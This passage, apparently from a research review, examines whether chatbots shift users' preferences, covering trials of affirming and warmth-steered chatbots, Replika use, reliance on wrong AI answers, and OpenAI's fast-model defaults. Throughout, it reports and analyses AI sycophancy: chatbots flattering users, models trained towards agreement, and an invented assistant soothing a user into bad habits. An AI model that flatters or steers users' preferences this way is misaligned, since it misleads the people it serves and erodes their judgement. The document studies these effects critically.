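Learning that the chatbot was good is a weaker explanation for why fewer participants chose people. Participants could pick both, so they had a reason to add the chatbot but no obvious reason to drop their friends. They learned nothing new about those friends during the month, yet the share of the personal group choosing a person fell by 10 points. Some may have moved to "no preference", which was also an option, or decided that they no longer needed a second listener. The fall is still the best sign in the data that something besides participants' opinion of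 AI had changed. Testing whether their preferences had shifted would have required asking them again after a period without the chatbot.

People can also draw the wrong conclusions from talking to a chatbot. In the live conversations run by Cheng and colleagues, who had fixed both chatbots' verdicts in advance, 7% of people with the approving chatbot described it as objective or unbiased, about the same as the 8% of those with the disapproving one. A user who correctly learns that a chatbot makes her feel better can still wrongly conclude that it has weighed her case. People who expected a friend to need more effort to understand them had also received no new evidence about the friend. These are changes in belief rather than preference, but either could keep someone from calling a friend.

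At the end of their study, Cheng and colleagues told participants that the chatbot's stance had been assigned by the experiment and was not a real judgement of their behaviour. They did not then ask again who wanted to return to the chatbot. That would have been a more direct test, because it could have separated the people who valued the chatbot as a fair judge from those who wanted its approval anyway.

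### When nobody else is free

Some people turn to an assistant because no person is available. In their essay *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out that trouble often comes late at night, during working hours or just after a row with the person one would normally confide in. Friends may also judge, misunderstand or feel burdened. The essay cites a US survey in which about a quarter of users had turned to AI for emotional support. Lonely people were overrepresented in that group, but it included many others.

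Suppose talking to a friend is worth 8 to a man and talking to a chatbot is worth 5. He talks to the chatbot at two in the morning, when his friend is asleep, but talks to his friend at breakfast if the friend is free. His use of the chatbot might rise from nothing to an hour a week without any change in how he ranks the two, and he would be better off than without it. If he decides that friends are overrated because he can never reach one, he has adapted his preferences much as Elster's fox did when it decided that the grapes it couldn't reach were sour.

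An affirming chatbot could become an easy substitute for talking to a friend. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who had talked to one felt less need to discuss their problem further, so someone might skip calling a friend without ever deciding that they prefer the chatbot. Over three weeks, however, people with the affirming chatbot spent as much time with others as the neutral group did. They may have seen their friends as usual but talked about other things.

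Loneliness does not explain the results of that trial either, because the effects were no larger among people with weaker social ties. But the trial does not show why people turn to assistants in ordinary life, because the researchers paid everyone in the chatbot groups to talk to a chatbot, whether or not they had a friend available.

Shi and colleagues worry in their essay that an assistant's constant availability will make it harder to return to people. They reason that because people are sometimes tired, busy or distracted, turning to them seems like more effort once an effortless alternative exists. This is plausible for someone who has friends and gradually stops calling them. For someone with nobody to call, the alternative to an assistant is having no one to talk to, and none of these trials measured how such a person fares with an assistant and without one.

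### What the trials varied

None of these studies compared assistants that had been trained differently. Like Ibrahim and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-4o different instructions for their live conversations. Because models tend to affirm users even without instructions to do so, the model behind the neutral chatbot in the three-week trial also rewrote each reply to remove validating language. Shi and colleagues varied the partner in their short experiments, and varied the topic and whether people used text or voice in the month-long one.

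The essay on emotional dependence argues that companies' pursuit of engagement makes assistants more agreeable, which draws people to them more strongly. The month-long trial doesn't test this because every participant talked to GPT-4o. Participants might have shifted their preference towards AI just as much if they had talked to an assistant that wasn't trained on user feedback.

Cheng and colleagues gave their participants' conversations to ordinary versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5, which endorsed the users about as often as the chatbot told to approve. So the approving chatbot was about as agreeable as the products people were using in 2025. But a product can become sycophantic through its original training text or its paid raters as well as through its users' reactions. The Decoder reports that Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft manager, claims developers deliberately trained a model to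 be sycophantic after users reacted badly to its honest assessments of their personalities. If he is right, users' displeasure shaped at least one assistant, but this is one man's account and doesn't show how large the effect was.

Training an assistant on user feedback could change users' preferences much less than replacing a neutral chatbot with an affirming one. Suppose that training moves an assistant a quarter of the way (an invented figure) from the neutral chatbot to the affirming one, and that the effect on people is also a quarter as large. People's preference for friends and family as advisers would then weaken by about 0.09 points out of 7 instead of 0.37. A simple two-group comparison would need about 7,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,364 people across four groups.

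## Whether the appeal lasts

People often enjoy a thing less the more they have of it, which psychologists call habituation. If users habituate to an agreeable assistant, their ratings of it should fall, and any change it has caused in their preferences may stop growing or reverse. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants' preference for the affirming chatbot appeared early and persisted. But people can keep preferring the same adviser while their enjoyment of each conversation changes, so ratings from every session help show whether they are habituating.

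### Turning warmth up and down

Kirk and colleagues collected such ratings for a month. They varied how far a chatbot sought a relationship with its user, for example by joking, claiming feelings and experiences, or expressing investment in the friendship. They did this with a steering vector. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them in a series of layers. A steering vector is a direction in those numbers that goes with some trait, and adding it to the model's activity turns the trait up:

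$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here $h$ is the activity at one layer, $v$ is the vector and $\lambda$ is the dose. The team took about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one relationship-seeking reply and one relationship-avoiding reply. They adjusted $v$ until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made them less likely. In the trial, $\lambda$ took five values from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm), and 0 left the model, Llama-3.1-70B, unchanged.

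A written instruction to be friendly would have been simpler than steering, but users can override it. When simulated users asked for a different style partway through a conversation, the style of instructed models shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while that of steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

The vector changed the model's sycophancy as well as its warmth. Over a slightly wider range of doses than the trial used, the model's score on tests of sycophancy rose from 37% to 89%. The results are therefore relevant to sycophantic assistants, but they can't show whether people were responding to friendliness or to agreement.

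### How the lead shrank

The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, who talked to one version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. After each session, they rated how engaging, likeable and helpful the chatbot was from 0 to 100.

In the first session, the relationship-seeking versions (those with a positive $\lambda$) scored 11 points higher for engagement than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the lead was 4 points. The warm versions lost 0.17 points a session and the cold ones gained 0.19, so the lead in session $s$ was roughly

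$$L(s) = 11 - 0.36\,(s-1).$$

Over the month, the warm versions lost only about 3 points out of 100. Slightly more than half of the drop in their lead came from people growing to like a chatbot they had at first found dull. If the lead kept shrinking at the same rate, it would disappear in the seventh week, but the trial ended too early to show whether it does.

Warmth made no significant difference to how helpful people found the chatbot. The average gap was 0.2 points (95% interval about −1.9 to 2.3) and did not change significantly over the month.

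People liked a moderate dose of warmth ($\lambda = 0.5$) best. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the replies of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and placed the median 2025 model at about $\lambda = 0.28$. If the scale applies across models, a developer who followed users' ratings in 2025 would still have had a reason to make a typical assistant warmer, but only up to about $\lambda = 0.5$.

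The effect of conversation topic followed a similar pattern. Half the participants discussed personal matters and half discussed British policy. Participants rated the personal conversations 2.6 points more engaging at first, but the difference was not significant over the month as a whole, and they rated the personal conversations 4.3 points less helpful. Perhaps people had said what they wanted to say about their troubles by the second week.

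### Attachment as the novelty fades

While engagement with the warm versions slipped, some signs of attachment grew.

| Measure, from 0 to 100 | Warm versions compared with cold | Course over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 points | Rose 1.9 points a week overall, faster with warm versions |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell 1.7 points a week overall, faster with warm versions |
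| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Asked only before and after the trial |

Kirk and colleagues interpret this as users continuing to want the AI while liking it less. They concede that excitement also fades in good marriages while attachment deepens, but argue that a healthy relationship would not leave people feeling less understood. Still, users of the warm versions felt more understood than users of the cold ones, so they may have been sad to lose the AI because it still helped them feel understood.

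The rise in sadness came mostly in the fourth and final week. Participants reported how sad they were that their conversations were "finished this week", which meant a weekend's break in the first week but losing the chatbot for good in the last. This change in meaning could explain much of the rise, but it explains less of the gap between warm and cold versions, because everyone faced the same ending.

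The wish for future companionship is better evidence, since the team adjusted for what people had said before the trial. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single session with the chatbot, and its warmth had no significant effect on this wish a month later. But people in the month-long trial answered on their last day with the chatbot, while those in the single-session study answered after a month without it. The effect of repeated use might also have faded after a month away, so comparing the two studies doesn't show that the effect needs repeated use.

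At the end, 44% of participants stayed to say goodbye to the chatbot. On average, they were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to warm versions than to cold ones, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version.

The team then sorted individuals by whether their liking (the ratings of engagement and likeability) and their wanting (the sadness) rose or fell over the month. About 23% liked the chatbot less but wanted it more, which is fewer than chance would produce and so is weak evidence that many people were becoming dependent. Liking fell for about 41% of participants and wanting rose for about 68%, so if the two trends were unrelated, $0.41 \times 0.68$, or 28%, would be in this group. The actual share was smaller because liking and wanting tended to move together.

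The comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern. The difference was one more for every 11 people when comparing those who had both a warm version and personal topics with those who had neither. However, the sorting used only the direction of each person's trend, so a drop in liking of a fraction of a point counted the same as a large one.

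Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health or on a combined measure of loneliness and social ties. Conversations with the warm versions lifted people's mood slightly more, but this benefit also shrank. People may still have enjoyed the chatbot without any lasting benefit, just as they can enjoy a thriller that doesn't make them less lonely.

### When nobody pays people to come back

Kirk and colleagues shut their chatbot down, so nobody could return to it. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) studied a chatbot that people could keep using afterward. They randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, an AI companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants earned bonuses for keeping up the daily activity. Four weeks after the study ended, the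 researchers asked them whether they had continued.

| Answer four weeks later | Replika (65 people) | Word games (65 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Had continued after the study | 22% | 62% |
| Were still continuing | 9% | 40% |

This evidence suggests that three weeks of daily conversation left most people with little desire to keep using the companion. The word games are a demanding comparison, because millions of people play them without being paid and a new puzzle appears every day. Even so, 9% is a low rate of continued use for a product that is said to be hard to give up. But the participants hadn't sought out a companion, and people who choose to download one may respond differently. Some participants may also have stopped using Replika because they preferred another chatbot.

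In an earlier study that Guingrich and Graziano describe, 118 people had seven short conversations with a chatbot called Mitsuku over three weeks and found it less socially attractive as time went on. Mitsuku was a much weaker conversationalist than current assistants, so its limits, rather than repeated contact itself, may explain the decline.

The Replika group did not differ significantly from the word-game group in loneliness or social health. But each group had fewer than 80 people at the end, so the trial had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.45 standard deviations or more. The effects of an affirming chatbot in the larger trial by Ibrahim and colleagues were smaller than that. After one and two weeks, the Replika group reported a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to, by about half a point on a five-point scale, but the difference was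 gone by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a wish to connect with other people, though the questions were not specifically about other people.

### Loneliness and dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use in the 28-day ChatGPT trial in which more people came to choose an AI for personal troubles. According to Guingrich and Graziano's summary, participants became slightly less lonely over the month but also socialised slightly less. Those who spent more time with the chatbot tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it.

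Neither result shows what effect the chatbot had. Every participant used one, so loneliness might have fallen anyway. Participants also chose how long to talk beyond a daily minimum, and lonely people may talk more. The researchers randomised the topic and the use of text or voice, but a revised version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports no significant effects of these conditions. Someone can therefore become more willing to confide in a chatbot without becoming measurably more dependent on it, at least over a month.

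Dependence might take longer to develop. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, followed up 114 American adults from a five-week 2024 experiment. In that experiment, some participants used a chatbot every day for social and emotional purposes, while others used AI as they normally would.

| Average score | June 2024 | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated dependence on AI (5 to 20) | 6.01 | 6.33 | 6.87 |
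| Motivation to use AI (1 to 4) | 2.13 | 2.36 | 2.17 |
| Positive attitudes to AI (1 to 5) | 3.84 | 3.90 | 3.65 |
| Negative attitudes to AI (1 to 5) | 3.45 | 3.54 | 3.17 |

These people appeared to become more dependent on something they liked less. The rise in dependence is unlikely to be due to chance. Its 95% interval, calculated from the spread that Suh and colleagues report, runs from about 0.5 to 1.3 points. A change of that size is detectable with 114 people because the study compares each person's scores over time. But the average remained close to the minimum score of 5, and only 41% of people scored higher at the end than at the start.

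The panel can't show what caused the rise, and neither could a larger one. Assistants improved over those 14 months and spread into more kinds of work, and someone who now uses one for half her job may sensibly report relying on it more. Suh and colleagues say they can't separate changes in the systems from changes in the people. The people who dropped out were younger and more impulsive than those who stayed, and more of them reported a mental-health condition, so the results may not hold for users at greater risk.

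The original experiment does offer a comparison between assigned groups. A year later, the group once told to use chatbots for emotional purposes averaged 7.06 for dependence, and the other group averaged 6.58. The interval for that difference runs from about −0.4 to 1.4 points. That range includes both no lasting effect and an effect larger than the whole panel's rise, so the small sample does matter for this comparison.

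The fall in positive attitudes is also poor evidence that liking had faded. The questions were about AI in general, and someone can enjoy their assistant more than before while thinking worse of the industry. Negative attitudes fell too, which suggests that people's opinions had become milder. A scale of problematic use came closer to measuring whether people felt drawn to chatbots without enjoying them, with items such as opening a chatbot without meaning to. Only seven people scored above its midpoint, and Suh and colleagues used it only in 2025, so nobody knows whether those scores had risen.

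### A brake, or a pull that outlasts the pleasure

If people return to an assistant only while they enjoy it, habituation limits sycophancy, because falling ratings and visits weaken the developer's incentive to train for flattery. The size of this effect depends on when the developer collects the feedback. A developer who compared first sessions in Kirk and colleagues' trial would see a much larger lead for the warm versions than one who compared twentieth sessions, though both would still choose the warm versions on engagement alone. Within the month, then, habituation would have weakened the pressure towards warmth without reversing it. A product that is gaining users quickly also gets feedback from many newcomers, who have not yet become habituated.

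If people still want to use an assistant after they come to like it less, their ratings would fall but they would return as often as before. A developer who trained or selected on return visits would then keep rewarding whatever brought them back, so the drop in liking may not act as a brake. The sadness and the wish for future companionship in the steering trial suggest this could happen, but both are reports of feelings, not of use. In the Replika trial, where the researchers asked about actual use, most people had stopped. The two findings are compatible, because people can be sorry when something ends and still not seek it out again.

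A trial could decide between these readings by randomly assigning people to warm and cold versions, letting them use the assistant as often as they like for several months without paying them, and recording their enjoyment after each visit.

| What to measure | If people return only for enjoyment | If wanting outlasts liking |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid visits | Fall as enjoyment falls | Hold steady or rise as enjoyment falls |
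| How long people will wait for a conversation | Shorter as enjoyment falls | As long as before, or longer |
| Enjoyment that people expect just before a visit | High enough to explain the visit | Too low to explain it, yet they come |
| Visits after a month without access | More to the warm version only if people enjoy it more | More to the warm version even if they enjoy it no more |

The researchers would need to ask how much people expect to enjoy each visit, because a person can return to a disappointing chatbot out of optimism. If she expects to rate her enjoyment 80 out of 100 but rates it 60 every time, her expectation is wrong, and the visits should stop once she corrects it. The researchers would also have to ask what each visit was for, since people return to an assistant they find dull if it does their accounts.

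A falling rating might mean only that people had become harder to impress. The researchers could offer people a blind choice between a warm and a cold version at the start and again at the end, which would show whether preference for the warm one had declined. To keep the question about sadness from changing its meaning in the final week, the researchers could end each person's access on a randomly chosen date and compare people losing the chatbot after two weeks with people losing it after twelve.

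## Whether people come to accept quick answers in place of their own effort

In information work, the easy substitute is a fluent answer used in place of a checked one or the user's own thinking. Suppose a trainee lawyer used to find and read the relevant cases herself, but now asks an AI assistant for a summary and copies it into her memo. This change has three possible explanations, and each needs its own test.

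| What may have happened | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| She accepts summaries without checking them | Put an error in a summary and see whether she catches it |
| She has lost the skill of finding cases | Take the assistant away and see how well she manages |
| She no longer wants the slower, better thing | Offer her a summary and a checked memo for the same effort, tell her how reliable each is, and see which she picks |

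Only the last is a preference shift. She could skip the checking on a busy Friday and still do it as well as ever on Monday, or lose the skill and wish she still had it.

### Adopting wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied what they call "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides her own intuition and reasoning. They contrast this with cognitive offloading, in which she hands a tool a defined subtask, such as a sum, and stays in charge of the problem.

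Their participants attempted seven puzzles, each of which had a tempting wrong answer. In a puzzle of this type, for example, a notebook and a pen cost $2.20 together, and the notebook costs $2 more than the pen. Many people answer that the pen costs 20 cents, but it costs 10. Some participants could consult GPT-4o on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation.

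The first experiment had 359 participants. Those with the assistant consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles.

| Condition | Puzzles solved correctly |
|---|---|
| No assistant | 45.8% |
| Assistant available and correct | 71.0% |
| Assistant available and wrong | 31.5% |

When people consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they gave its answer 80% of the time. Many would have reached the same wrong answer by themselves, so that figure overstates how often they relied on the assistant over their own judgement. People without the assistant got 54% of the puzzles wrong. The difference of about 26 points is a better estimate of how often the bad advice caused a wrong answer, but it is rough because the people who consulted the assistant may have been worse at puzzles to begin with.

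Relying on the assistant was also less foolish than it sounds. If it is right a share $q$ of the time and people use it as they did here, they solve

$$0.710\,q + 0.315\,(1-q)$$

of the puzzles. This exceeds the 45.8% they managed alone once $q$ is above about 0.36. Even an assistant that was wrong half the time raised the average score to about 51%. Someone who accepts answers from a much more reliable assistant may be using her time well, although she will miss most of its mistakes.

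A user may not realise how often an AI assistant makes mistakes. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants with an assistant were about 12 points more confident in their answers than those without one. Their confidence did not fall significantly when the assistant gave them more wrong advice.

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. If people turn to an assistant mainly to save time, a deadline should make them use it more. Participants consulted it on 50% of puzzles with the deadline and 54% without, and were about as likely to follow its wrong answers. The deadline made people less accurate with or without the assistant. Thirty seconds may have been too short to type a question and read the reply, so the result doesn't show that time is irrelevant.

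The third experiment tested whether people would scrutinise the answers more if they had a reason to. About half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. When they consulted the assistant and its advice was wrong, they rejected it 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the other group. They evidently still cared about being right, or at least about the money, and could put in more effort when they had a reason to. However, the payment and the feedback came together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

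Wrong advice still hurt people who took greater care. The paid group solved a single puzzle correctly 64% of the time without the assistant but only 46% of the time when wrong advice was available, a drop of about 19 points, compared with 12 in the unpaid group. People who try harder get more answers right on their own, so wrong advice can spoil more of them. With an assistant that was right half the time, the paid group averaged 63%, so it no longer helped them.

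People's beliefs about the assistant explain much of this behaviour without any change in what they want. Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar finding by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming that people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge, memory and reasoning accepted its advice more often. Both findings are correlations. Still, someone who expects a quick answer to be correct can accept it without lowering her standards.

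### When the assistant disappears

If people have got used to quick answers, they may give up sooner when they have to work without them. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments that tested this. Some participants worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and others worked without it. The researchers had given GPT-5 each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the answer. They then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone faced three more problems alone.

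People could skip any problem. Their pay didn't depend on how many they solved, and the researchers had told them that wrong answers carried no penalty, so a skip mostly meant that someone didn't want to try.

| Final three problems | Solved: AI group | Solved: no-AI group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: no-AI group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design (585 people) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
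| Reading comprehension (168 people) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

In the first experiment, the team excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, which it acknowledges is a flaw. This removed people who were bad at fractions from the group without AI, but such people in the AI group could pass by copying answers. The team excluded 26% of the group without AI and 3% of the AI group, so the AI group probably contained more weak solvers by the final test.

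The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the assistant appeared. It also gave the comparison group a sidebar that later vanished, so both groups had a similar interruption. With these changes, the difference in problems solved fell from 17 points to 6 but was still statistically significant. The difference in skipping fell from 9 points to about 2 or 3 and was not significant. Its 95% interval runs from about 2 points less skipping in the AI group to 6 points more.

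The evidence that people become less persistent is mixed. The reading experiment found a clear difference, but it was the smallest of the three experiments and counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip. The evidence that people solve fewer problems without the assistant is more consistent, but they may have missed a chance to improve rather than lost a skill they already had. Fractions get easier with practice, and the comparison group had practised on every problem while many in the AI group were getting answers from the assistant.

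In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, the 61% of assistant users who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the group that never had AI. This suggests that getting complete answers does more harm than getting hints or clarification.

But people chose how to use the assistant. The few who said they hadn't used it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the group that never had it. The assistant can't have improved the scores of people who didn't use it, so they were probably keener or better at fractions from the start, even though the three easy problems at the beginning had shown no significant difference between the groups. Those who asked for answers may likewise have been less interested to begin with.

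Even if the increase in skipping is real, it may not come from a change in preference. Liu and colleagues suggest two other causes. Seeing a machine finish a problem in seconds may change people's standard of comparison, so that a minute feels like a long time to spend on it. People who never struggle with a problem also don't find out that they could have solved it, so they may underestimate their ability. Participants might also have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing the assistant. They took the test immediately after losing it, so nobody knows whether they would have skipped the same problems the next morning.

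### Losing a skill and still valuing it

A 15-minute experiment is too short for people to really lose a skill. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, as do Liu and colleagues, which raised the concern that doctors who perform colonoscopies had become worse at working without AI after working with it. Unlike people learning fractions, these doctors already had a trained skill to lose. However, the study was observational, so other changes in the doctors' work could have contributed.

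Liu and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which high-school students who practised maths with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version that guided students through the work instead of simply giving answers partly prevented this, so the harm depends partly on how the assistant helps.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and how much they learned from them. The pattern varied with supervision and age, and the paper interprets it as cognitive surrender across a whole population. The effect of supervision suggests a more ordinary explanation, that many students have always wanted to finish their homework sooner and an assistant lets them do so when they are unsupervised.

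People who lose a skill may still value it. Young adults surveyed by Milton and colleagues said that depending on chatbots had weakened their abilities and left them feeling inadequate. Someone who feels inadequate because her writing has got worse still wants to write well. Those who called themselves dependent also agreed more strongly than others that they used chatbots to improve their abilities. These are self-reports from one survey, so they can't establish that anyone's abilities declined. But they count against the idea that people who rely on quick answers no longer care about anything better.

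Losing a skill could still change a person's preferences. If the trainee lawyer avoids cases for years because she has become slow at reading them, she may eventually decide that reading cases is pointless.

### Fast and slow models in ChatGPT

Companies have far more data than researchers on whether people will wait for a better answer. ChatGPT offers fast models, labelled "Instant", and slower reasoning models, labelled "Thinking", which use more of OpenAI's computing and make the user wait longer. Users' approval tends to make answers longer and therefore more expensive to produce, but answering faster may both please users and save the company money.

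When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it added a router, software that decides which model should handle a request. Fortune (2025) reported that the router switched to deeper reasoning when a question seemed to need it. According to The Decoder, Sam Altman said this had raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. OpenAI then let users override the router by choosing between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" (The Decoder, *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*).

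In December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning for ChatGPT users on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription. They would get GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking from a menu. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT — Release Notes* that the change was "to maximize choice". The Decoder reports that the company also said feedback had shown that these users preferred the standard chat experience. Subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans kept automatic switching.

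On 10 January 2026, OpenAI then reduced the Standard and Light thinking times for its slower model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, because it had "observed users prefer faster responses". It made another small cut to Standard on 3 February after testing. It had also reduced the Extended setting by mistake in January, and restored it on 4 February. OpenAI said it adjusts these settings through continuing experiments on the balance between quality and speed. In August 2026, it announced a "Think" option on the web that lets Free and Go users have the assistant reason through harder questions.

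OpenAI made these changes to suit what it thought users wanted. They affected defaults and thinking times, so they don't show what training on user feedback did to the model. OpenAI also hasn't published the measurements behind its claim about faster responses. Users might have rated quick answers higher, sent more messages or abandoned slow answers, and each would support a different conclusion.

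Another explanation is that OpenAI wanted to save money, the motive given in the headline of Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. Leaving the Thinking option in the menu is consistent with that motive, since an option that few people select costs little to keep. Users may also have preferred faster answers, which would have given the company two reasons for the same decision.

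### Why people might choose speed

The router figures show that usage is a poor measure of what people want. Among free users, use of reasoning rose at least sevenfold when software began choosing for them, but nothing suggests that their desire for careful answers grew as much. A fall after December 2025 likewise wouldn't show that they had stopped wanting careful answers, because most people leave settings alone and some will not know what "Thinking" does.

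Even someone who knows exactly what it does can sensibly choose the fast model. Let $p_s$ be the chance that the slow answer is right, $p_q$ the chance that the quick one is, $L$ the time she loses if she relies on a wrong answer, and $t$ the extra wait. If she cares only about her time, waiting is worthwhile when

$$(p_s - p_q)\,L > t.$$

Suppose a slow model is right 96% of the time, a fast one is right 91% of the time, and the slow one takes 45 seconds longer. A user should wait for the slow model only if a mistake would waste more than 15 minutes of her time. She should therefore use the fast model for a question about a film and the slow one for a question about her tax return.

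Now suppose the fast model improves to 94%. The threshold rises to 37.5 minutes, so she should choose quick answers more often, even though her preferences haven't changed. Fast models have been getting better. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), OpenAI described the Instant model that became the default in May 2026 as more accurate than the one it replaced. A researcher who saw people move towards quick answers over those months would have to allow for this improvement.

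The calculation assumes that she knows how reliable each model is. But the puzzle experiments suggest that people often can't tell a right answer from a wrong one by reading it. If she can't, she will notice the wait but not the difference in quality.

People may also have wanted fast answers before assistants existed. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argues that people have been trained to equate faster with better. Search engines alone have given people immediate results for years. Altman's figures are partly consistent with an older habit, since hardly any free users were using reasoning models before the router arrived. However, many of those people had already used ChatGPT's fast models for some time, so the figures can't show whether they preferred speed before using ChatGPT or whether ChatGPT helped form that preference.

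If assistants create a taste for quick answers, long-term users of fast assistants should have a stronger taste for them than similar people who have used slower, more careful assistants. OpenAI could test this by randomly giving new users a fast or slow assistant by default, then checking their beliefs and later choices, as in the hypothetical trial of quick and checked answers.

Neither Shaw and Nave nor Liu and colleagues offered people a later choice between a quick answer and a slower, better one, and OpenAI's public accounts include no such test. The experiments with faulty advice and the trials that remove the assistant measure what people do with or without an answer in front of them, rather than which kind of help they want. Researchers could get closer to that by extending the trials. They could randomly give people an assistant that supplies answers or one that supplies only hints,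 let both groups practise until they are equally good at the task, and a week later ask which kind of help they would like for something they need to learn.

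## Which shifts are objectionable, and how training could avoid rewarding them

If a trial showed that training on user feedback had changed what people want, the change might still be harmless. Teachers and therapists also change people's preferences, often at those people's request. Carroll and colleagues point out that influence may be the main purpose of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot.

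Nadia, an invented user, writes short stories. In January she wants her assistant to tell her what is wrong with them. By December she would rather be reassured that they are good, and reassurance takes less work to provide. This is a preference shift because she can still get criticism with no extra effort, she knows what it is good for, and her new preference has lasted through two months without the assistant.

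Saving the provider money doesn't make the change objectionable. If an assistant had secretly worked on Nadia until she craved twenty-page critiques, that would be objectionable even though it cost the provider more. But a provider that saves money when she stops asking for criticism has an interest in thinking the change was good for her, so its opinion deserves less trust.

### Four tests on one case

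We could ask whether the earlier Nadia would object. She probably would, because in January she wanted editors to accept her stories and thought praise would get in the way. Her opinion is useful because the assistant hadn't influenced it yet, but she also hadn't lived through the year. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences change both what a person knows and what she cares about, so holding her to her current values could prevent the change. Letting earlier selves veto such changes would rule out many that people later welcome. For example, a man who dreads fatherhood may be glad of it afterwards.

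Another test is whether the later Nadia endorses the change. She does, and says she enjoys writing more, but whatever produced her new preference may also have produced her endorsement of it. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant has learned in training that soothing people's worries satisfies them more than encouraging good habits, so it soothes her, and she ends up eating badly without guilt and truly satisfied. A more demanding test would be to tell Nadia how she came to like praise, then ask her again. Her endorsement counts for more if she learns that developers trained the assistant on other people's thumbs-up and she doesn't mind.

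A test of the process asks whether the influence was open and resistible. It was open if Nadia could have known that the assistant was becoming more flattering, and why. It was resistible if she could have stopped it at a reasonable cost. That cost can be higher than it looks. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models a user who decides deliberately whether to start a session but then stays for as long as impulse keeps her there. The algorithm maximises the time she spends. Suppose reassuring sessions last 20 minutes and critical ones 10. If Nadia accepts whatever comes, the algorithm gains nothing by offering criticism. To change that, she has to accept reassurance less often than

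$$\frac{\text{length of a critical session}}{\text{length of a reassuring session}} = \frac{10}{20}$$

of the time. She must therefore turn down more than half of the reassuring sessions and give up whatever good they would have done her. Shirali proves that this pays only for users who look far enough ahead. The model holds a user's interests fixed within a session, so it describes the difficulty of resisting rather than how people change.

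The remaining test is whether Nadia is worse off by a standard that doesn't depend on the opinion of her earlier or later self. We could count how many of her stories editors accept, or compare her judgement of her work with theirs. Whether either measure is relevant depends on why she writes, since she can ignore what editors think if she writes for pleasure.

Small changes in Nadia's story make the tests disagree. In every version below, the later Nadia endorses the change.

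| Version of the story | Earlier Nadia objects? | Open and resistible? | Worse off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant drifts towards praise unannounced, and editors accept fewer of her stories | Yes | No | Yes |
| The assistant drifts in the same way, but she has stopped submitting and writes for pleasure | Yes | No | Probably not |
| She knowingly picks an encouraging style, and editors accept fewer of her stories | No | Yes | Yes |
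| She knowingly picks it after criticism had stopped her finishing anything | Possibly, if she had thought suffering made her serious | Yes | No |

The process test mainly checks whether someone wronged her, and the independent standard checks whether she was harmed. If she now writes happily for pleasure after a change nobody told her about, she may have a complaint about how it happened without being worse off. If she knowingly chose encouragement and her stories suffered, she is worse off but has little to complain about. Her endorsement can't separate these cases, because she gives it in all four.

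We can settle a disagreement between selves by giving weight to each self's values. According to Tomašev and colleagues, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that rational choice should follow a weighted combination of a person's past, present and future values. Suppose the two Nadias give each session the following points, which are invented for illustration.

| | Criticism | Reassurance | No assistant |
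|---|---|---|---|
| January Nadia | 7 | 4 | 5 |
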